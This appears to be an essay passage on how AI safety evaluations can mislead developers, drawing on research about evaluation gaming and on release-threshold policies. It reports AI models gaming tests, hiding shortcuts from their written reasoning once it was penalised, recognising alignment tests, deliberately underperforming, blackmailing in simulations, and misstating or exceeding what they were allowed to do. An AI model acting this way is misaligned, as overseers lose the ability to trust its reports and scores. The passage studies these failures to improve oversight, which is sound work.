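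A model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which is some evidence against this. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did so.

Bad reasons may carry over to new situations if good ones do. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes a model that cheated more after training on examples that all showed honest solutions. A follow-up analysis found that half of the written reasoning in the examples mentioned a test case, and about a third stated an intention to pass the tests. The model may have learned this preoccupation with tests along with the honest conduct.

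### Two models with the same score

Training on the largest set of near-copies and training on the advice data each reduced misbehaviour to about 1 per cent. The two models differed on the wider assessment, but someone who saw only that figure could not have known this. Schultzberg describes this problem with releasing products on the basis of an evaluation alone.

The near-copies of the tests probably improved the score in a way that had little to do with Claude's general conduct, much as lessons in test-taking raise a pupil's marks without teaching the subject. The advice contained nothing that resembled the tests, so it had to work in some other way.

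However, the wider assessment is also only a measure, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes audits of this kind as "only proxies for real-world misalignment". The advice data may also have had an unfair advantage, because Claude wrote the answers to fit its constitution, and an automated grader with similar standards might reward their style as well as the conduct.

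A comparison of two models that Anthropic released provides some further support. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the tests, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone when tested. Kutasov and colleagues report that it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. But the two models differed in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the cause than the controlled experiments are.

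Anthropic also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. These scores are limited evidence of progress, because Haiku 4.5 was also trained on near-copies of the test, and later models may have been contaminated by training on text about it. Kutasov and colleagues say that a rate of zero does not guarantee safety in all situations.

Anthropic kept looking for other problems, and in the summer of 2026 it ran new simulations on models from six developers, including Claude Opus 4.5 and several later Claude models (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists cases in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud or falsified labels used to monitor AI. Researchers who had surrogated on the blackmail test would have had no reason to run these simulations.

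### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to find out how the model reached its answer. The reasoning is especially useful for catching reward hacking, in which a model in training earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Reward hacking is the training counterpart of evaluation hacking.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by stopping the shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

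According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the drop in wording was. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26 per cent rise means it took 126 over the same number of tasks at the end.

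| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned | 89 | 80 | Down 10% |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 | About four times as many |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 | Up 26% |

A developer who counted suspicious words would have reported a 61 per cent improvement while the problem grew by a quarter. The number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The count of suspicious words may have fallen further because the model described the shortcuts it still mentioned more briefly or in other terms.

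The visible measure improved because training strengthens whatever leads to the highest total reward. Shortcuts still earned a reward for the task, but the penalty meant that a shortcut earned more without a confession than with one. The same could happen at the help desk if the company read technicians' notes and docked their pay for admitting that they had left a server broken. Technicians would soon stop writing such admissions, but they might still leave servers broken.

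Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the penalty. The amount of hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant there, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, but no evidence that it caused the rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway. The run was small and not part of any production model.

Google cites this run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy removes the most direct pressure to hide shortcuts, but it may not be enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on toy problems, found that penalising a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its answer also removed the mention from its reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the penalty only discouraged the model from drifting too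 far from its earlier behaviour, but the model still learned to hack while its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

In its run, Google examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. This avoided surrogation, which would have meant treating clean reasoning as honest work.

### When a model recognises the test

A safety score can also mislead because the model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, encountered this in their 2025 work on covert misbehaviour. OpenAI's o3 model occasionally wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment". OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) recounts that the researchers found this awareness causally influenced how often the model misbehaved.

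A mere correlation between test awareness and good behaviour would have been less worrying. It could arise without one causing the other if some scenarios are both obvious tests and easy to handle well. To show that awareness changes behaviour, researchers have to keep the scenario the same and vary whether the model treats it as a test. If its behaviour then changes, part of its good score depends on the test setting and may not carry over to ordinary use.

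In the 2026 study, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya looked for the remarks at a stage of o3's training that came before any safety training, when the model was learning to solve hard problems through trial and reward. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training contained no such tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so o3 wasn't calling every test an alignment test.

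Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader habit they call metagaming: reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored when the task doesn't mention this. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not seem to explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same.

This makes it harder to interpret a good score after safety training. In one test, the model records readings that exceed a required limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of the problem-solving stage and o3's release, misbehaviour in this test fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI has not yet been able to tell whether the model learned to keep honest logs for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Google's run shows that a drop in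 such writing is not enough to settle the question.

The same stretch of training had a different effect on a test in which a high score on a set of questions would lead to an unwelcome consequence, such as the model not being deployed. Metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. Thinking about the grader therefore doesn't always make a model behave better, and a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every safety score.

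More recent OpenAI models have also shown more metagaming as their training progressed. It is rare in ordinary use: OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. However, these figures include only metagaming that the models wrote down.

Evaluation awareness is close to the opposite of surrogation, because it means noticing the difference between a test and real use. The two can make each other worse. The better a model is at telling tests from real use, the riskier it is for a developer to equate test results with safety.

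### What passing a thousand tests is worth

Kovařík and colleagues show that how much a test reveals about a model depends heavily on whether the model can recognise the test. In their example, a company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its new coding assistant is misaligned, meaning it would write insecure code on purpose. The company assumes a misaligned assistant would do so in 1 per cent of tasks. It runs 1,000 tests and finds no insecure code.

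A misaligned assistant would have a 0.99^1000 chance, or about 0.004 per cent, of passing every test. If the assistant passes them all, the chance that it is misaligned therefore falls from 50 per cent to less than 1 in 20,000.

But this calculation assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. A misaligned assistant that recognised every test and then behaved well would be certain to pass, so passing would leave the chance of misalignment unchanged at 50 per cent.

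Even a modest chance of recognition makes a large difference. Suppose the company thinks that one in ten misaligned assistants could recognise every test. After 1,000 clean results, nearly all the other misaligned assistants have been ruled out, and the chance that this one is misaligned is about

0.1 / (0.1 + 1) = 9 per cent.

Another 1,000 tests of the same kind would barely change that figure. The company would do better to spend the money on making its tests harder to distinguish from real work, or on a different kind of evidence.

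The argument holds even if the assistant has no conscious intentions. Kovařík and colleagues point out that an AI only needs to behave as if it were reasoning strategically, and the digital organisms behaved this way without any reasoning.

### From fictional offices to real ones

The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues are strong evidence about cause because the researchers changed the training, kept the starting model the same, and compared the results. Nobody could run such a controlled comparison at Wells Fargo. Small models with a better start also kept their lead when the researchers trained them further with rewards for harmless behaviour. But that further training targeted safety, so it doesn't show that the lead would survive a long period of training on other tasks.

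It is less clear how far the results extend to other models. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized Claude models. Anthropic also applied the methods to its larger models and saw improvements, but it changed other things at the same time. Newer models are much more capable and may respond differently.

The hardest step is inferring real-world behaviour from a test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of deception, self-preservation and other behaviour that could make AI hard to control. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered all of it, and would generalise to real use. No study rated well on generalising to real use, mostly because the settings were artificial.

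The review rates the evidence that models deceive people strategically as "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence rather than the likelihood of the danger. It gives a lower rating to the evidence for situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own circumstances. The strongest study found evidence against situational awareness, and the others couldn't distinguish self-knowledge from memorised facts. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what current models can recognise.

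Developers may be unable to get better evidence about the most dangerous behaviour responsibly. They can't, for example, give a model the chance to blackmail a real employee to find out whether it would. Uuk and colleagues therefore caution against treating weak evidence as a sign that the danger is small. Developers can still watch how models behave in ordinary work, but some serious failures may be hard to detect this way.

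None of these experiments tested what developers believe. The researchers understood the difference between a score and safety, since most of their work went into finding where the score failed to reflect safety. But their colleagues may see only the final figure. A manager who reads "blackmail: 0 per cent" in a summary, without knowing how the model was trained, is in much the same position as John Stumpf was when he learned that Wells Fargo had dismissed only 1 per cent of its branch staff for sales violations.

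## Safety evaluations that decide whether a model is released

The manager who reads "blackmail: 0 per cent" may also have to decide whether to release the model. Several AI developers have policies that tie this decision to test results. Under such a policy, the developer sets a capability threshold and uses an evaluation to detect whether a model has reached it. If it has, the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a delay.

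### From a test result to a decision

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use these weapons needed stricter protections against misuse and theft. Under the policy, Anthropic could release a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place.

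It would be irresponsible to test whether a chatbot can help a student make a weapon by letting a student try, so evaluators have to use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work. Suppose experts answer 80 per cent of the questions correctly and the model answers 55 per cent. The decision to release the model then rests on three inferences: that a model scoring below experts couldn't give a student much practical help, that it is therefore below the threshold, and that it is therefore safe to release.

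Any of these steps can fail. The questions may leave out the stage where most amateurs get stuck, and the model may be good at that stage. Users may get more out of the model than the evaluators did, just as Claude 3.7's coding score rose by eight points when it had better tools. And because the threshold covers only weapons, a model can be well below it and still deceive its users. Requiring a margin below the threshold allows for some of this error, but only if the people making the decision remember why the margin is there and don't surrogate by treating "below the threshold" as "safe".

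A test of this kind is also better at ruling danger out than at confirming it. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that passes may or may not have it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe how tests lose their power to discriminate as models improve. In their model, a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, and it loses value as developers become familiar with it:

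information from a question = φ(difficulty − ability) × (1 − exposure),

where φ is a function that peaks at zero. If every leading model can answer 80 of a test's 100 questions, only the other 20 can distinguish between them. A model that gets half of those 20 right has a standard error of about 11 percentage points on them, compared with 5 points if all 100 questions were still informative. Writing new questions at the frontier takes increasingly scarce experts, so the tests become more expensive to replace as the models become more capable.

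### When safety scores rise with capability

A safety score can also go up without any work on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond general capability. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on common tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about three-quarters of the variation, so they used it to measure general capability. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking.

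Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It could also depend on the formula used. For calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one formula gave a very high correlation and another gave a low one. For a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, the correlation between safety and capability was negative, meaning that more capable models were more dangerous. The researchers worried that a developer could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

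A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful. If a more capable model repeats fewer falsehoods, a truthfulness test should show it, and users benefit whatever the cause. The correlation matters for judging whether a good score reflects work on safety or just general capability. Suppose safety scores have a correlation of 0.8 with capability, and both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model with a capability of 2 has a predicted safety score of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so a score of 1.6 is no evidence that its developer did anything special. A model of average capability that scores 0.9 is less safe by this measure, but it is 1.5 standard deviations above the average for models of its capability, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.6. Researchers looking for methods that improve safety should study the second model. Someone choosing which to release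 might prefer the first, unless its extra capability would make its remaining failures more harmful.

A safety benchmark isn't valid just because its scores correlate weakly with capability. A score can improve for reasons that have little to do with capability or safety, as it did when Anthropic trained Claude on near-copies of the blackmail test. Desai and colleagues also found that a test of social bias ranks models much as reasoning tests do, which suggests that safety scores can still track capability.

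The evidence on some dangers is too thin for this kind of analysis. Uuk and colleagues found only two studies of autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help, and the results conflicted. They rated the evidence on situational awareness from "weakly plausible" to "highly implausible", depending on how strictly they scored the studies. A company that sets a threshold for either ability has to choose a test before researchers agree on how to measure it.

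### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One worry is that each generation of models could help build the next one faster than people can make it safe. An earlier version set the threshold at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company or dramatically accelerate progress.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, based partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found the evidence inadequate. The survey had a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but the survey alone would have been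 a poor reason to accept it.

By the summer, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The problem extends beyond Anthropic. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

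Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy's threshold, which no longer requires a model to match a researcher. The company now meets it when it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

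In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It judged that the public report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

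METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, which a model can cross without being very dangerous. Being below the threshold also doesn't establish that a model is safe.

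### What METR could measure

METR published a separate investigation on the same day in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, who held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR estimated that an index combining scores on many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

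If that interval is read as a range of plausible values, there is roughly a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is above 2. (METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, may also differ slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy.) Whether that chance is enough to act on depends on how much harm each mistake would do, so the statement that the figure is "not yet" 2 is of little use for the decision. Acting makes sense if missing a real crossing would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as a false alarm (0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1), which is probably true for a threshold meant to warn of catastrophe.

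The index has the usual weaknesses of benchmarks. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR also had better evidence, but it discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public sees only the part of the case that METR was allowed to make.

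Readers outside the company therefore have a prominent number and little else, which makes surrogation more likely. METR's conclusion was about how fast models were improving on well-specified tasks, and METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. News reports have to simplify, but this one treated improvement on those tasks as the speed of development itself.

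An overall acceleration just below 2 can also hide a much larger change within a company. Suppose half of the progress in capabilities comes from more computing power and half from better methods, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. For overall progress to double, methods must improve three times as fast, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple economic model that Cotra uses, in which labour and computing power matter equally, tripling the output of ideas without more computing power takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. By the same rough calculation, an overall acceleration of 1.8, which is below the threshold, takes 2.6², or nearly seven, times as much.

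### Meeting a threshold by expectation

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to its amended prospectus, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it based this on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", and not on the performance of the models it already had. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

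This decision is evidence against surrogation among Anthropic's leaders. If they had confused the measured acceleration factor with the danger, a figure below 2 would have reassured them and they would have waited for the next one. The private August report is further evidence, because whoever wrote it knew that the true acceleration might be above the threshold. The understatement that METR criticised was in Anthropic's public statements, so readers of those statements were the people most likely to form a false belief.

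It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic's leaders thought in general. Companies about to sell shares have legal reasons to disclose risks, and METR's findings had appeared five days earlier. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this investigation, had already argued publicly that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The company may have been responding to these pressures as well as to its own forecasts.

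### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it wasn't reliable enough to release. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

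An evaluation therefore constrained the company that ran it, at a commercial cost, which makes it hard to argue that safety tests are only for show. Wells Fargo's leaders, by contrast, dismissed warnings about their sales targets.

OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is less informative about surrogation. A company would hold back a model that failed a safety test whether it believed that passing proves safety or only that passing is some evidence of it. The two beliefs lead to different responses only when the result is good, and this result was bad. OpenAI also had other reasons for caution, after a summer of reports about AI systems misbehaving.

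It is usually easier to justify relying on a bad test result than on a good one, because a model that misleads users in a test has shown that it can, even if the setting was artificial. Good behaviour may mean that the model is honest or that it recognised the test. Comparing a model with its predecessor on the same tests also removes some shared errors, though not if one model is better at recognising tests.

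The next model will be harder to judge, because OpenAI now knows which tests blocked the release of this one. OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer. But if developers train the next model on situations much like those tests, it could pass without becoming much more honest elsewhere, as happened with training on near-copies of the blackmail test. Developers have more incentive to train for a test that has blocked a release than for one that never has, so the first good result after a failure deserves extra scrutiny.

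### Reviewing and retiring measures

Gasser and colleagues (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that building better tests isn't enough, because developers and models will adapt to those too. They want regulators and other oversight bodies to examine the tests as continuously as they examine the AI. A test affects a model's training only if developers train on the results or on something related to them, and Google's policy of not penalising written reasoning shows that developers can choose not to. Gasser and colleagues therefore overstate one point when they say that nothing stands between an evaluation and a model's adaptation to it.

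Gasser and colleagues mainly propose a regular, independent review of whether each measure still tracks what it is supposed to track. Warning signs include a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences among the best models, contamination, and scores that improve while results in the real world do not. The first two are ambiguous because they also appear when all the leading models have become good at something. The last is the most informative, but detecting it requires data on what models do after release. They cite a March 2026 report in which NIST found that monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before it.

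Data on the worst dangers will always be scarce. After twenty releases without a catastrophe, the risk per release could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Reviewers would have to use smaller incidents, which may not predict large ones. Randomised audits suit ordinary product changes but are of limited use when a single failure could be disastrous.

Gasser and colleagues also want several measures that constrain one another instead of a single combined score. For example, a model that scored 95 for resisting misuse, 90 for reliability and 40 for honesty would average 75. It would pass a combined standard of 70 but fail if each score had to be at least 60, because its high scores could not make up for its low honesty score.

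Each extra test is another chance to wrongly fail a safe model. If each of five independent tests wrongly fails 5 per cent of safe models, together they will fail about 23 per cent. One test can make up for another only if they have different weaknesses. A model that can recognise one artificial test can probably recognise five, so the company would do better to replace some of the artificial tests with records of ordinary use.

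Finally, the proposal would give each major evaluation an expiry date, after which it would no longer count unless somebody had shown that it still worked. At present, a measure stays in use unless critics show that it has failed. Wells Fargo kept its sales goals for 14 years after setting up its first task force on abuses. But the right expiry date is hard to choose. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23 to 80 per cent in eight months, so even a one-year limit would have been too long, while a limit of a few months would make it hard to compare models over time.

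### Tests that developers can't predict

Another approach is to hide which tasks will count. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models this as a game between an evaluator, who wants models to do well on everything that matters to society, and a developer, who wants a high published score. Each knows about only some of the relevant tasks. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks that leaves some out, the developer may do best by neglecting the omitted ones. If the evaluator instead picks a task at random from a secret set, the developer has to prepare for whatever it thinks might be in the set.

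Suppose the developer can test whether a model refuses dangerous requests in English and in other languages, but the evaluator has only the English test. The developer can release either of two models (the figures are invented).

| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow model | 95 | 50 |
| Broad model | 90 | 85 |

If the developer knows the test will be in English, it chooses the narrow model. Suppose instead that the test is secret and the developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it will be in another language. The narrow model then has an expected score of 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 50 = 81.5, and the broad model 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 85 = 88.5. The broad model has the higher expected score whenever the developer puts that chance above 12.5 per cent. The evaluator can therefore encourage an improvement it cannot measure, because the developer overestimates what the evaluator can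 test.

The effect fades as the developer learns what actually comes up. Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator draws k tasks in each round, the loss to society after t rounds is at most

4B × kt / (kt + N),

where N is the number of tasks that exist and B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. With scores from 0 to 100, 1,000 tasks and 10 drawn per round, the loss is at most about 15 points after 4 rounds and 36 after 10. After about 33 rounds the limit exceeds 100 points, the largest loss possible, so the guarantee is worthless. The formula also assumes that the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters to society, and gives those beliefs as much weight as N observed tasks. A developer that learned faster could exploit the test sooner.

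Drawing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes scores noisier. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, its average score has a standard error of 20 points with one task and about 2 with 100 tasks from a large pool. Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator can eventually restore the right incentives by continually adding tasks it learns about from outside. They illustrate the trade-off in a partly simulated experiment based on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, so it hasn't been tested on companies that have something to gain.

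The model is difficult to apply to safety for two reasons. It assumes that performance on a task is the same in the test and in use, which rules out evaluation awareness. Its objective is also a high average, and an AI system that behaves well on 999 tasks but helps with a bioweapon on the thousandth would still have a high average.

Keeping test questions secret from a developer requires an outside evaluator, because a developer that runs its own test knows the questions. Esposito and Zhang recommend publishing the test procedures but keeping questions secret while they are still in use, with independent governance and public funding. They argue that private test makers will invest too little because they receive only part of the value a good test creates.

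Independence is hard to arrange when the developer controls access to the model. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. But if no review had appeared, readers could not have known whether Anthropic had vetoed it or no review had taken place.

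### The proposals and the experiments on people

Some of these proposals resemble remedies that researchers have tested on managers and chess players.

| Proposal for AI | Closest remedy tested on people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Several measures with separate minimums | Pay based on several measures | Less surrogation, though Wells Fargo's staff gamed several measures at once |
| Regular reviews and expiry dates | Letting managers change their measures | Less surrogation, but only in a changing environment and when choices had opportunity costs |
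| Written risk reports with outside review | Narrative reporting | Less surrogation when the boss would read the explanation |
| Secret, random tests | None | Unknown |

The AI proposals only partly resemble the experiments on people, which tried to change what somebody believed about a measure, while most of the proposals try to keep the measure accurate. A secret test might even increase surrogation, because if it works well, executives will have more reason to trust the score and less reason to ask what it leaves out. An expiry date might reduce surrogation by making somebody explain every year what the test is for.

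Anthropic's policy is an informal example of measures that managers can change. The company had issued eight versions by May 2026, and version 3.4 followed in July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision is reasonable in a field that changes this quickly, and the results from Wang and colleagues suggest that it could remind people that the threshold is not the danger itself. But a company that can revise its thresholds can also make them easier to stay below, as managers can with their own measures. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy voluntary, and the personal commentary *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the company could always revise it, although many people had thought it was binding. An outside reviewer could help by checking the old and new thresholds against the same evidence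 and publishing both results.

Nobody seems to have tested these remedies on the people who decide whether to release AI models. Researchers could do so without a dangerous model by giving safety managers at several companies the records of older models whose behaviour after release is already known. Half would see each model's test results marked "above threshold" or "below threshold", and half would see the same results with a short account of what the tests did not cover. Each manager would then predict which models had caused problems in use, with a prize for accuracy. If those who saw only the labels trusted the "below threshold" models too much, and the others did not, companies could improve release decisions simply by adding such an account to the test results.
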